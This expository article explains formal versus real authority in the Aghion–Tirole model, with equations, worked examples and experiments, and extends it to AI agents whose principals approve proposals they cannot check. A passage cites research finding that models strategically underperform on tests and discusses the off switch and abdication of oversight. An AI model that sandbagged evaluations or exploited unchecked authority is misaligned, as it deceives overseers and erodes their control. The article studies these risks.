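# Formal and real authority when AI agents hold the relevant information

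## What formal and real authority are

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to overrule it. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right. The economists Aghion and Tirole built a theory on this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The same person often has both, but the person with the right to decide lacks real authority when they know much less about the matter than whoever prepares the decision.

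Suppose a manufacturer needs a new supplier of metal castings. The head of operations gives the job to an AI agent, a software system that can carry out many-step tasks on its own. The agent collects bids from sixty foundries, reviews their accounts, delivery records and draft contracts, and proposes one foundry, with a page of reasons. She may reject the proposal, and company rules require her signature for any contract to be valid. But she has not read the other fifty-nine bids and does not know how the agent weighed a low price against the risk of late delivery. She has no better candidate in mind, so she signs. She had formal authority over the contract throughout, and she had some influence because she wrote the brief. But the agent made the choice among the sixty foundries, since she would have signed for a different one if it had proposed that one instead.

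Economists describe such a relationship with two roles. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone makes a decision, and the agent is the party that gathers information and proposes or carries out the decision. By convention the principal is "she" and a human agent "he". Aghion and Tirole had in mind pairs such as a board of directors and its management, a chief executive and a division manager, or a thesis adviser and a student. One person can fill both roles at once. The head of operations is the principal of the AI system and an agent of her own board. (The word "agent" has a separate history in computing, where it means software that acts with some independence. The AI system in the example is an agent in both senses.)

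A contract, corporate charter, law or settled custom will usually show who has formal authority over a decision, and ownership of an asset may show it too. No document shows who has real authority, because that depends on what each party knew when the choice was made, and it can change from one decision to the next under the same organisation chart. Agreement between the parties doesn't show who was in control either. Aghion and Tirole state that an informed principal picks her own preferred option, which may or may not coincide with her subordinate's. If the head of operations had spent ten years buying castings and knew the foundries well, she would have had real as well as formal authority over this contract, even if she had approved exactly what the agent proposed.

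### Where the distinction comes from

The social scientist Herbert Simon defined authority by what the subordinate does. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), he wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of the decision's merits. In *Administrative Behavior* (1997; first edition 1947), Simon emphasised that the subordinate follows the decision without independently examining whether it is a good one. The superior seeks acquiescence and does not need to convince the subordinate.

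Rank plays little part in this test, so Simon concluded that authority can run upwards and sideways as well as down. In his example of upward authority, an executive leaves a decision about filing cabinets to his secretary and accepts her authority by taking her recommendation without reviewing it. The case above is close to this, with a foundry in place of the filing cabinets and an AI system in place of the secretary. Authority can also run sideways. Simon argued that a line officer who follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions is subject to the accountants' authority in that area.

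Even if authority flows in every direction, Simon argued, people turn to the formal lines of authority to end an argument when they cannot agree. These lines carry weight because they usually go with the power to appoint, discipline and dismiss. His earlier article gives the example of a city's training officer who has authority over the police department's training officer only as a specialist. If he disagrees with the police chief, who is that officer's formal superior, the chief's knowledge of police problems will settle the matter and the specialist's knowledge of training will count for little. Formal authority therefore matters when people disagree, but a superior who has no view of her own has no basis for disagreeing.

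Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, turned the idea into a model of the employment contract, which he distinguished from a contract of sale. The worker lets the boss choose what he does on the job, within an agreed range called his "area of acceptance". Aghion and Tirole opened their paper by citing this work and described authority as a right to select actions. The filing-cabinet secretary, who has authority in Simon's account, has real authority without formal authority in their terms, and this distinction lets one ask how she got it.

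The German sociologist Max Weber observed that the officials of a modern bureaucracy do not own the offices, equipment or funds they work with, and must account for their use. Yet he thought that a trained permanent official was more likely to get his way in the long run than the cabinet minister nominally above him, because the minister is not a specialist. Bureaucratic administration, he wrote, means "control on the basis of knowledge". These remarks appear in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of his work on economy and society, which his wife Marianne published after his death, in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021).

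Weber had two kinds of knowledge in mind. One is technical training, which a minister could in principle acquire or hire. The other comes from doing the work, and consists of familiarity with particular facts and a store of documents that nobody outside the office has. Officials tend to guard this second kind, and Weber connected the "official secret" with their striving for power. He considered only the capitalist entrepreneur relatively immune from the rule of the experts.

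Aghion and Tirole took from Weber the idea that unequal information separates the right to decide from control, and they found this separation at every level of a company. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, the board may be under the sway of the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Each level is entitled to overrule the one below it, but people near the bottom may actually choose the projects without any formal right to do so. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

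Aghion and Tirole added an explanation of why people with formal authority let better-informed subordinates decide. In their formal model, the principal can reverse her subordinate's decision whenever she likes, but she holds back when he is much better informed and his aims are not too far opposed to hers. Formal authority also affects who becomes informed, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to find things out.

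### Delegation, rubber-stamping and abdication

When an agent's choice goes through unchanged, at least three different things may have happened, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

Delegation, in the strict sense, transfers the right to decide, so the principal cannot overrule the agent. Aghion and Tirole count a contract that gives an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision as delegation. The transfer seldom covers every decision. Company directors have wide powers to run the business, while shareholders keep formal authority over a few matters such as mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of directors. In halfway arrangements, the agent may go ahead without prior approval, but the principal can still stop him later, though only with great difficulty, much as a legislature can remove a president by impeachment. In the castings example,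 the company would be delegating if it let the AI agent place any order below, say, €20,000 without a signature.

The language of rights applies only loosely to machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) holds that organisational rules can give authority to a system's outputs even though the system does not have authority as a human office-holder does. On this view, delegating a decision to an AI agent means adopting a rule under which its output takes effect without anyone's consent.

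A principal who rubber-stamps a proposal keeps the right to decide, but approves the proposal without knowing whether it is the best one for her. This is sometimes negligent, but Aghion and Tirole showed that a sensible principal may do it deliberately. The head of operations, for example, could pick one of the other foundries herself, knowing that some would be ruinous but not which ones. She could refuse them all and go without castings. Or she could accept the one foundry that someone with roughly compatible aims has looked into. If these are her options, accepting that foundry is the best choice.

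This defence holds only if the agent knows something and his interests overlap enough with hers. The case for signing unread would be much weaker if the software came from a firm that earned a commission from one of the foundries and the head of operations had no idea how much this biased the proposals. Even when signing unread makes sense for each decision, the combined result can be bad for her. An executive with formal authority over too many matters has little time to learn about any of them, and Aghion and Tirole describe her as losing effective control and endorsing many projects that are not the best for her.

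A working definition of abdication is keeping formal authority while no longer being able to tell when to use it, or no longer being able to use it in practice. Suppose that, five years later, the company in the castings example has closed its purchasing department. The AI agent now draws up the shortlist and writes the report on how last year's supplier performed. Orders reach the head of operations for signature the afternoon before the production line would run out of parts. She has the same right of refusal as before, but she would have no way of noticing if the agent's choices had begun to work against the company. If she did notice, refusing would halt the factory.

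Aghion and Tirole mention a milder version of this in a footnote. Company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the annual report or the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives. They still have a vote, but they have waited until it is too late to use it effectively. An examiner can start earlier with the next student.

Rubber-stamping and abdication look the same at the moment of signing, because in both cases a person approves something she has not judged. A principal who rubber-stamps for good reasons relies on a belief that the agent's aims are close enough to her own, and she can still correct that belief by having a proposal checked now and then or by listening when a customer complains about cracked castings. A principal who has abdicated may hold the same belief, and it may even be true, but she would keep holding it if it were false. The boundary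 is a matter of degree, and deciding which side a real case falls on requires testing whether the principal could still detect a bad proposal and do something about it.

Political scientists have long used "abdication" more broadly, for the loss of control that may follow when a legislature or an electorate delegates power. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *The Logic of Delegation*, describe a conventional wisdom in their field that delegation always ends in abdication, usually gradually and sometimes abruptly. Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *Representation or abdication*, explain that this pessimism arises because principals and agents often have conflicting interests and principals lack information about their agents. Both works reject the pessimistic conclusion. *The Logic of Delegation*, which studies the US Congress, argues that the effectiveness of delegation depends on how well a principal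 delegates and hardly at all on how much.

That reply seems logically right. Someone can give away a great deal of formal authority and remain in a strong position if the terms are clear and they have a way to find out what happens next. It is just as possible, and easier to overlook, that an executive who has never delegated anything on paper may have lost control of all of it. But this optimism depends on institutions. In Kiewiet and McCubbins' account, congressional parties pursue their goals through committees and subcommittees as well as executive agencies, so a party has more than one body working for it. The head of operations in the fifth year has only one AI agent, which also provides the reports on its own work.

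### Why AI agents raise the question again

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classic theories of decision rights, from Simon's to Aghion and Tirole's, largely predate modern AI and do not explicitly consider an organisation in which one of the decision-makers is an AI model that adapts as it goes. When the subordinate is an AI agent, the gap in knowledge is larger and harder to close. A human subordinate reads at about the same speed as his boss and knows more because he has spent longer on the matter, so if she cared enough she could usually clear a week and catch up. An AI agent can read all sixty bids with their annexes, and recompute the cost of each under hundreds of assumptions about prices and delays, before she has finished the first. She cannot make up that difference by working harder. The advantage also extends beyond a single specialism. Weber's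 official was an expert only in his own department, but the same AI system may prepare the supplier contract, the sales forecast behind it and the legal memo that goes with it.

How much real authority an AI system has depends largely on where an organisation places it in the decision process. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* contrasts two ways of handling the same recommendation. In one, staff can question it and a human manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, it becomes a default assignment, and employees must justify any departure. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on the experience of people who work with AI, found both patterns in practice. In healthcare, clinicians kept the final decision and regarded overriding the system as part of their job. In the management cases, the system's output had become the directive around which people organised their work,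 and one participant compared it to "a new manager". In finance, the system made the consequential decision and employees had to explain it to customers.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even while managers retain formal sign-off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an early attempt to apply Aghion and Tirole's model to AI, used it to analyse the off switch, the most basic formal authority a person can have over a machine. To use the switch well, a person needs to know when the machine is about to do something she would not want, and the machine may be the only one that can tell her. Its incentive to tell her then matters as much as whether the switch works.

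## The Aghion–Tirole model, step by step

The model has two players, a principal and an agent, and a list of at least three possible projects. A project might be a supplier, an investment or a new product design. The players can carry out one project or none, and carrying out none gives both players a payoff of zero. At the start all the projects look alike, so neither player can tell a good one from a ruinous one without investigating.

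### Players, payoffs and timing

Each project would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as perks, new skills, a chance to show his ability, or less work. Her favourite project brings her a profit of B, and his favourite brings him a benefit of b. Both players know the values of B and b, but not which projects yield them.

Aghion and Tirole use two congruence parameters, α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, to describe how far the principal's and agent's interests agree. The principal gets αB on average from the agent's favourite project, and the agent gets βb on average from hers. If α = 0.6, the agent's favourite gives the principal 60% of her best possible result on average, and if α = 1, she loses nothing by letting him choose.

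In a simple special case, only two of the projects are any good, and each player gets the full prize from one and nothing from the other. Then α and β both equal the probability that the two players prefer the same project.

In the basic model, Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent dislikes income risk so much that bonuses have no effect on him. He therefore receives a fixed wage, which they set at zero. The principal can influence him only through who has authority and how much she finds out for herself.

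Events then run in four steps:

1. The principal decides whether she or the agent will have formal authority over the choice.
2. Each of them privately investigates the projects.
3. The one without authority tells the other as much as he or she likes about what the investigation turned up.
4. The one with authority picks a project, or none.

Investigation either succeeds completely or fails completely. The agent chooses a probability e of learning what every project is worth to both players, and this effort lowers his payoff by g_A(e). With probability 1 − e he learns nothing. The principal likewise chooses her checking effort E, which lowers her payoff by g_P(E). Both functions rise more and more steeply, so a little investigation barely lowers a player's payoff, and neither player can be certain of success.

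In the main version, the principal and the agent investigate at the same time. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who waits for the agent's proposal before investigating. This usually takes less of her time, because she can build on the agent's report, and the results are essentially the same.

### Why an uninformed principal approves

The head of operations in the castings example signed because her alternatives were worse. Suppose that three suppliers would bring her 1, 0 and a loss of 5, and that only the agent knows which is which. Picking blindly is worth (1 + 0 − 5)/3, or about −1.33, to her, and refusing all three is worth 0. The agent will not propose the supplier that would lose her 5, because it would be a disaster for him too. With α = 0.6, his proposal is worth 0.6 to her on average.

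The risk of a bad loss also deters an uninformed agent from proposing a project at random, since that would be as dangerous for him as for the principal. He instead admits that he has found nothing and recommends doing nothing, so the principal can infer from a proposal that he knows something.

Most of the results do not depend on whether the principal can verify what the agent tells her. She can check hard information and see exactly what his project will bring her, but she has to take soft information on trust. She approves his project in both cases, because Aghion and Tirole assume that even a project that suits him better than her won't leave her worse off than doing nothing.

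Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. Suppose one of the projects that the agent might want would lose the principal money, and the agent's information is hard, meaning it can be verified. She can then refuse to approve his proposal until he produces evidence that it is not the one that loses money. Her formal authority gives her some protection even when she is uninformed, although she still cannot use it to get the project she likes best.

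### When the principal keeps authority

If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent has proposed. If she is uninformed and he is informed, his favourite goes through. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. Adding up these cases gives the expected payoffs:

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The term (1 − E)e is the probability that the agent has real authority, which requires the principal to fail to become informed and the agent to succeed.

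Each player chooses an effort at which a little more investigation would cost exactly as much as it is worth. Writing g′ for the cost of the last bit of effort, the conditions are:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The left side of the first equation is what the principal gains by being informed. She gets B instead of the αeB she would expect from relying on the agent. She therefore checks more when the stakes are high, and less when the agent is well aligned with her or works hard. In the second equation, the agent benefits from being informed only when the principal is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more she checks, the less reason he has to find anything out. Aghion and Tirole call his effort to become informed his initiative.

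Aghion and Tirole explain why this result differs from the usual idea that supervision makes people work harder. In the standard economic models of monitoring, everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling company funds or cheating on taxes, and closer inspection deters it. In their model, nobody knows in advance which project is right, and the agent's job is to find out. An informed boss makes the agent's work redundant, so the agent does less of it.

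A principal may therefore be better off if checking becomes harder for her. She will be informed less often and will approve more projects that are not the best for her, but the agent will bring her proposals more often. Which effect is larger depends on the model's parameters.

### When the agent has authority

If the agent has formal authority and is informed, he picks his own favourite and she cannot stop him. If only the principal is informed, she suggests her favourite and he accepts it, since βb is better for him than nothing. The payoffs become:

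u_P = eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

u_A = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

and the conditions for the two efforts become:

(1 − e)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − βE)b = g_A′(e)

The principal's knowledge is now useful only when the agent has none, so she investigates less than before. The agent investigates more, because nobody can overrule him once he is informed, and he gives up only the βb that he might have received through her suggestion. Here too, different people can hold formal and real authority. With probability (1 − e)E, the principal is informed and the agent is not, so he follows her advice even though he has the right to decide.

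The central trade-off follows from comparing the two pairs of equations. When the principal delegates, she gets a more active agent and saves some of her own effort. But she gives up her favourite project whenever both of them are informed and disagree, and she has less reason to become informed.

A referee for the journal objected that delegation may reduce the agent's effort if he already knows of a project that he would enjoy but that would lose the principal money. If she cannot overrule him, he can choose that project without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole agreed that this could happen but replied that a sensible contract would exclude such a project beforehand, or give the principal a veto if its faults were discovered only later. With either safeguard, delegation raises the agent's effort again.

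### A worked example

Let both prizes be worth 1, so B = b = 1, and let α = β = 0.6. Investigation costs the principal E² and the agent e². (In the general form kE²/2, the checking cost k is 2.)

If the principal keeps authority, the two conditions are 1 − 0.6e = 2E and 1 − E = 2e, which give E ≈ 0.41 and e ≈ 0.29. If she delegates, they are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.6E = 2e, and the values swap, so E ≈ 0.29 and e ≈ 0.41.

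| | Principal keeps authority | Agent has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's checking effort, E | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Agent's information, e | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Principal's knowledge settles the choice | 41% | 17% |
| Agent's knowledge settles the choice | 17% | 41% |
| No project | 42% | 42% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Agent's payoff | 0.334 | 0.346 |

The principal does slightly better by keeping authority. Delegating would raise the agent's initiative by two fifths and save her some effort, but she gets only 0.6 on average from the projects he chooses, which outweighs those gains. Even when she keeps authority, the agent chooses the project about 17% of the time, which is about 30% of the cases in which they carry out a project.

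She seldom has to overrule him. Both players are informed only about 12% of the time. In the special case with two good projects, they disagree in 40% of the cases where both are informed, or about 5% of all decisions.

If α and β rise to 0.8, the ranking reverses, because the principal loses little when the agent's preferred project is chosen. She gets 0.391 by keeping authority and 0.398 by delegating. With these cost functions and equal congruence on both sides, the ranking switches at about 0.70. At exactly 1, the two arrangements are equally good because both parties prefer the same project.

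The example also shows why the principal might want to commit to checking less. Suppose α = β = 0.6 again, and that she could keep formal authority but commit in advance to a lower checking effort of 0.29. The agent, expecting less interference, would raise his own effort from 0.29 to 0.36. Her payoff would be 0.357, higher than in either column of the table. A promise would not be enough, because once he had made his effort, she would gain by raising hers to 0.39, and he can foresee this. To get the benefit, she needs a constraint that actually prevents her from raising her effort.

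### Which decisions to delegate, and who gets real authority anyway

Giving away formal authority can benefit the principal in two ways. It encourages the agent's initiative, and an agent who may decide things that matter to him will accept a lower wage or give up his say over something else. Leaving initiative aside, Aghion and Tirole show that the principal should compare her loss when the agent gets his way, B(1 − α), with his loss when she gets hers, b(1 − β). She should keep the decisions for which her loss is large relative to his. Employees usually choose their own clothes and haircuts because the choice matters a great deal to them and little to the firm.

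Aghion and Tirole find the same pattern inside companies, though it only roughly matches earlier studies of organisations. Head offices have traditionally kept decisions that affect the rest of the firm, such as advertising and bargaining with unions, and have often left manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions.

The principal's existing knowledge also affects whether she should delegate. Suppose her probability of being informed comes from long experience and does not depend on new effort. If this probability is at least α, she would prefer an agent with authority to stay ignorant, so that he would follow her advice, and she gains nothing by delegating. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of the activities they know best. The agent's trust in her is another reason to keep authority. A higher β does not affect her payoff while she has authority, but it would make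 the agent less active if he had it, since he would be content to let her find a project for him.

If she does keep formal authority, several features of the organisation still affect how much real authority the agent has.

| Feature | Effect on the agent's real authority |
|---|---|
| Number of subordinates | A principal with more people to supervise checks each one less, so each has more |
| Urgency | A principal with less time to investigate is more likely to sign unread |
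| Reputation for restraint | A principal who will deal with many agents may step in only on important matters, to protect their initiative |
| Performance measurement | When she can pay for good results, the agent proposes more and she checks less |
| Several principals | Sharing the profit can weaken each one's reason to check; sharing the right to decide can work either way |

Unlike a principal who rubber-stamps, a restrained principal may know that she would prefer another project. She lets the agent's choice stand so that he and his colleagues will keep looking for good projects.

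The business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s illustrates the row on performance measurement. The corporate office paid little attention to planning in the long-established businesses and controlled them through strict budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were new and results were harder to measure. Aghion and Tirole offer their model as an explanation for this difference.

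### The assumptions behind the result

An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal only because α is above zero. If the agent's favourite projects would lose her money on average, she would refuse every proposal, and her formal authority would at least work as a veto. But even a small α is enough for her to approve. In the worked example with α = 0.05, a proposal is worth on average a twentieth of her best result, which is still better than no project. She raises her checking effort to 0.49, yet the agent still chooses the project about 13% of the time.

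Information must also take effort to acquire. If the principal could learn everything without effort, she would always be informed, and formal and real authority would coincide. The agent would have no reason to investigate, since she would never need his proposals.

The model also assumes that nobody can describe the right project in a contract beforehand. If the principal could list the features a supplier must have and be sure that the list identified the best one, it would matter much less who made the choice. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks. In an earlier discussion paper, Aghion and Tirole allowed contracts to specify projects, though still nobody knew what the projects were worth. They found that, under weak assumptions and as long as the agent did not respond to money, the best contract still amounted to assigning authority to one side or the other, possibly by lot.

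The model also assumes that an informed agent knows everything about the projects, so he never proposes one he will regret, and the principal's knowledge can't save him from a mistake. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) changes this assumption. The agent looks for an idea without knowing what it will be worth to him or the principal. If he finds one, the principal investigates it and may turn it down. Her checking can help him, because she may stop an idea that would have been bad for both.

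Suppose 70% of his ideas would give each of them a payoff of 1, 20% would give each of them −2, and 10% would give him 1 and her −1. If she approves everything, an idea is worth 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4 to him on average. If she examines each idea and rejects those that are bad for her, it is worth 0.7 to him, so the agent has more reason to look for ideas when he expects her to check.

Now suppose that half of the ideas would give the principal and the agent a payoff of 1 each, 10% would give each of them −2, and 40% would give him 1 and her −0.5. Unexamined ideas are worth an average of 0.7 to him and examined ones only 0.5, because most of the ideas she rejects would have benefited him. This agent works harder if she doesn't examine his ideas, as in the 1997 model.

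Orzach and Quist had in mind Steve Jobs and Apple's industrial designers. Jobs once asked for fifty versions of a cardboard box before he approved one, yet designers often described his interventions as motivating. Orzach and Quist explain that he found flaws the designers had missed and cared about the same things they did. If he had cared mainly about cutting costs, the same attention to detail would have discouraged them. Orzach and Quist also show that a principal delegates only when this encourages the agent, so the older result holds in organisations that choose to delegate but not necessarily in those where managers are most involved.

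### Laboratory tests with people

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a computer game that people played for money. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One was face up and paid each of them 10 points. The other 35 were face down: one red card that was best for the principal, one blue card that was best for the agent, and 33 white cards that paid nothing. Picking a hidden card at random was therefore worse, on average, than taking the face-up card.

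The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it irrevocably to the agent. Each player then bought a chance, from 0 to 100%, of seeing all the cards. The cost rose with the square of that chance, up to 25 points for certainty. The player without the right could then recommend a card, and the player with the right chose one. In the main experiment, participants played ten rounds and changed partners after each. Including additional control experiments, 504 people took part, mostly students in Zurich.

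Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite card. The experimenters varied how many points the other player earned from that card. This changed how closely the players' interests agreed and whether a principal who cared only about her own earnings should delegate.

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Predicted choice | Principals who delegated | Principal's average earnings: kept / delegated |
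|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 / 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 / 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 19.1 / 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 18.4 / 26.6 |

The results strongly supported the model's account of how knowledge becomes control. Informed principals who had kept the right to decide chose their own favourite card every time. Uninformed principals followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases, and uninformed agents who had received the right followed the principal's in 96.5%. Informed subordinates recommended their own favourite card more than nine times in ten.

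The model predicted that principals would always delegate when interests agreed closely, but they did so in well under half of the rounds, and keeping authority cost them money. In the last row of the table, principals who delegated earned about 45% more than those who did not. Players chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues also asked the principals how hard they expected the agents to work. Judged by those expectations, 92% of the decisions to keep authority in that treatment looked like mistakes, assuming the principals would have responded sensibly after delegating. Practice helped only a little. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

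The players seem to have disliked being overruled. Some principals delegated, found their own best card and then watched the agent choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had earned the same amount without knowing what they had missed. In another treatment, a principal who delegated could neither investigate nor make a recommendation, so the agent could not overrule her. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in that treatment, against 41.3% in a comparable one where overruling was possible, even though delegating paid better there. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people fear the regret of knowing they could have had their way. Players who turned down more gambles in a separate lottery task, which the researchers used as a rough measure of regret aversion, also delegated less.

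Authority affected effort more strongly than the equations predict. In the treatment in the last row, agents' predicted effort was 35 without the right to choose and 55 with it, but the actual averages were 17 and 65. Subordinate agents in that treatment chose zero effort half the time, although the first five points of effort cost almost nothing. To test whether resentment was the cause, the experimenters let a computer decide at random who would have authority. The agents behaved much the same, so they do not seem to have been punishing principals for keeping authority.

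Expecting less interference had a much weaker effect. Under the model's equations, an agent without authority should have raised his effort by six points for every ten-point fall in the checking he expected, but he raised it by only 1.6 points. These expectations were not randomly assigned, so this estimate is less reliable than the comparison between agents with and without authority. Still, it suggests that a boss who keeps the final say but checks less may gain less initiative than the model implies, while one who gives the decision away may gain more.

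Principals kept the decision right in about a third of the rounds even when agents could not overrule them, so fear of being overruled does not fully explain why they kept it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that people value a decision right for its own sake, beyond what it helps them earn. FORRT's page on the paper, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a 2023 replication by Buffat and colleagues that confirmed the findings for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". Buffat and colleagues also tested teams. Teams that reached decisions smoothly placed much less value on the right to decide, often close to none, while teams that argued valued it very highly.

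A principal with this preference will keep formal authority over more decisions than is good for her, and the card game shows that she will nearly always follow the recommendation when she has learned nothing herself. But in the treatment in the last row of the table, players who kept formal authority put more effort into checking than predicted, averaging 58 rather than 45.

*When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) reports from experiments with investment problems that people may be less attached to control when using it takes thought. In the card game, players bought information with points, and once they had it, the best card was obvious. A principal with sixty bids to compare has to work out which is best herself, so she may give up control more readily than the players in Zurich did.

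## What changes when the informed party is an AI

A human subordinate in the Aghion–Tirole model limits how much he investigates because investigating takes effort and his boss may overrule him anyway. Neither reason applies in the same way to an AI agent. In the castings example, reading sixty bids takes some of the company's computing time, and the AI agent reads them just as closely whether or not the head of operations plans to read them herself. The simplest way to model this is to set the agent's information at e = 1, so that the AI always knows what every project is worth.

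*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect something close to this. It argues that automated execution is becoming an abundant commodity and that value is moving to verification and accountability. In the model's terms, e approaches 1 but the checking cost k stays well above zero.

### An agent that is always informed

If the principal keeps formal authority and her checking costs kE²/2, her payoff with e = 1 is:

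u_P = EB + (1 − E)αB − kE²/2

The earlier condition for her checking effort becomes (1 − α)B = kE, so:

E = (1 − α)B/k

(If this value is more than 1, she checks everything.) Substituting this value into her payoff gives αB + (1 − α)²B²/2k. The first term is her payoff from signing every proposal unread, and the second is what her checking adds.

In the earlier worked example, with B = 1, α = 0.6 and k = 2, the principal did best to keep authority when the agent was a human with costs similar to hers. The table compares that result with the result for an AI agent that is always informed.

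| | Human agent, principal keeps authority | AI agent, principal keeps authority | AI agent has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's checking effort, E | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agent's information, e | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Principal's knowledge settles the choice | 41% | 20% | 0% |
| Agent's knowledge settles the choice | 17% | 80% | 100% |
| No project | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.346 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

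In this example, the principal loses half of her control but is much better off. With the human agent, more than two decisions in five ended with no project because nobody had found one. The AI always has a proposal, and even a project that suits her only 60% as well as her favourite is better for her than no project. So the fact that an executive now approves most of what an AI system proposes does not show that the system has harmed her.

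The last column shows that one of the main reasons for delegating disappears with an AI agent. A human agent works harder once he has authority, but the AI's probability of being informed is already 1. If the principal gives it formal authority, she loses the fifth of cases in which she would have chosen her own favourite and gets no extra initiative in return. The same holds when the AI does not know everything, provided its effort does not depend on who decides. If e were 0.9 whoever had authority, she would get 0.59 by keeping it and 0.54 by delegating. Aghion and Tirole's other motive, that an agent with more say will accept a lower wage, also has no obvious counterpart in software.

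She may still want to delegate to save time. In the example, the right to overrule the AI is worth 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04 to her, or 4% of the value of her best project. If waiting for her approval loses her more than that, she should let the AI act without it. With a purchasing agent that places hundreds of small orders a day, the loss from waiting could easily exceed that amount. An older argument for delegating is that an agent without authority may distort its reports, so the principal does better to let it act on what it knows. *Behavioural feasible set* cites Dessein's 2002 result that delegating for this reason is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

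Easier checking now helps the principal without any drawback. Unlike a human agent, the AI does not work less when it expects her to check, so her payoff rises whenever k falls. If k drops from 2 to 0.5, she checks with E = 0.8 instead of 0.2 and her payoff goes from 0.64 to 0.76. She no longer has any reason to tie her own hands. (The effort of the people around the AI is another matter, since Athey and colleagues showed in 2020 that workers may stop paying attention when an AI frequently decides.)

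An AI system's apparent ability might still depend on what its users do with it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that researchers have occasionally found models underperforming strategically on tests. In their theory, a capable AI can pass for a less capable one, but not the other way round. They study a designer who tests an AI before deciding which actions to permit. If the more capable systems are also less biased, testing lets her do as well as if she had known each system's ability and bias from the start. If the more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help her, and she can do no better than to offer every system the same set of actions.

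### Believed and true congruence

Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows α. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of assumption unrealistic for AI systems. A manager who has worked with a subordinate for ten years has a fair idea of what he wants, but she may have used an AI system for only three months, during which its developer may have updated it twice.

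Write α̂ for the congruence she believes in and α for the true one. She decides how much to check from her belief, so E = (1 − α̂)B/k, but the projects she gets from the AI are worth αB on average. Her payoff falls short of the best she could have done by:

(α̂ − α)²B²/2k

If k = 0.5 and the true α is 0.6, a principal who knows this checks with E = 0.8 and gets a payoff of 0.76. If she instead believes that α is 0.95, she checks with E = 0.1 and expects a payoff of about 0.95, but gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.0025, or about 0.64.

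She loses as much from trusting too little as from trusting too much. If she thought α was 0.5, she would lose 0.01 through wasted checking, and if she thought it was 0.7, she would lose the same amount through missed projects. Misplaced trust does more damage when checking is easier (lower k). The same overconfidence reduces her payoff by 0.12 when k = 0.5 but by only 0.03 when k = 2. When checking is harder, she would have done little of it anyway, so a false belief changes less.

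The overconfident principal is also slow to correct her belief. In the special case with two good projects, the principal and the AI disagree 40% of the time when α = 0.6. A principal who becomes informed about 80 proposals in a hundred will find about 32 that she would have decided differently. The overconfident principal becomes informed about only ten and disagrees with four of them. Four in ten is still far more than the one in twenty she expected, so she could notice the discrepancy if she kept count.

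These formulas depend only on her average estimate of α, which is too simple when large errors do disproportionate harm. Bergemann, Koh and Morris measure an AI's bias by how far its action is from the best one, and let the loss grow with the square of that distance. If a system is certain to be off by 1, the designer's loss is 1. If it is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, its average bias is zero but her loss is 4. She can also cap the first system's actions if she knows that it errs upwards, but she doesn't know in which direction to restrict the second. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" for how narrowly her beliefs about the bias are spread. They find that interpretability is more valuable when the average bias is smaller, and that reducing the average bias is more valuable when interpretability is higher.

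She could also try to measure α. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose treating language models as economic agents and estimating their preferences from their choices in the games that experimental economists use with people. Developers could then retrain a model towards a formal description of the preferences they want and test it again before release. In a proof of concept, retraining shifted a leading model's measured preferences and made it behave more safely outside the area of training. A buyer would still have to find out whether preferences estimated in a game carry over to the choice of a foundry.

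### When a proposal may do harm

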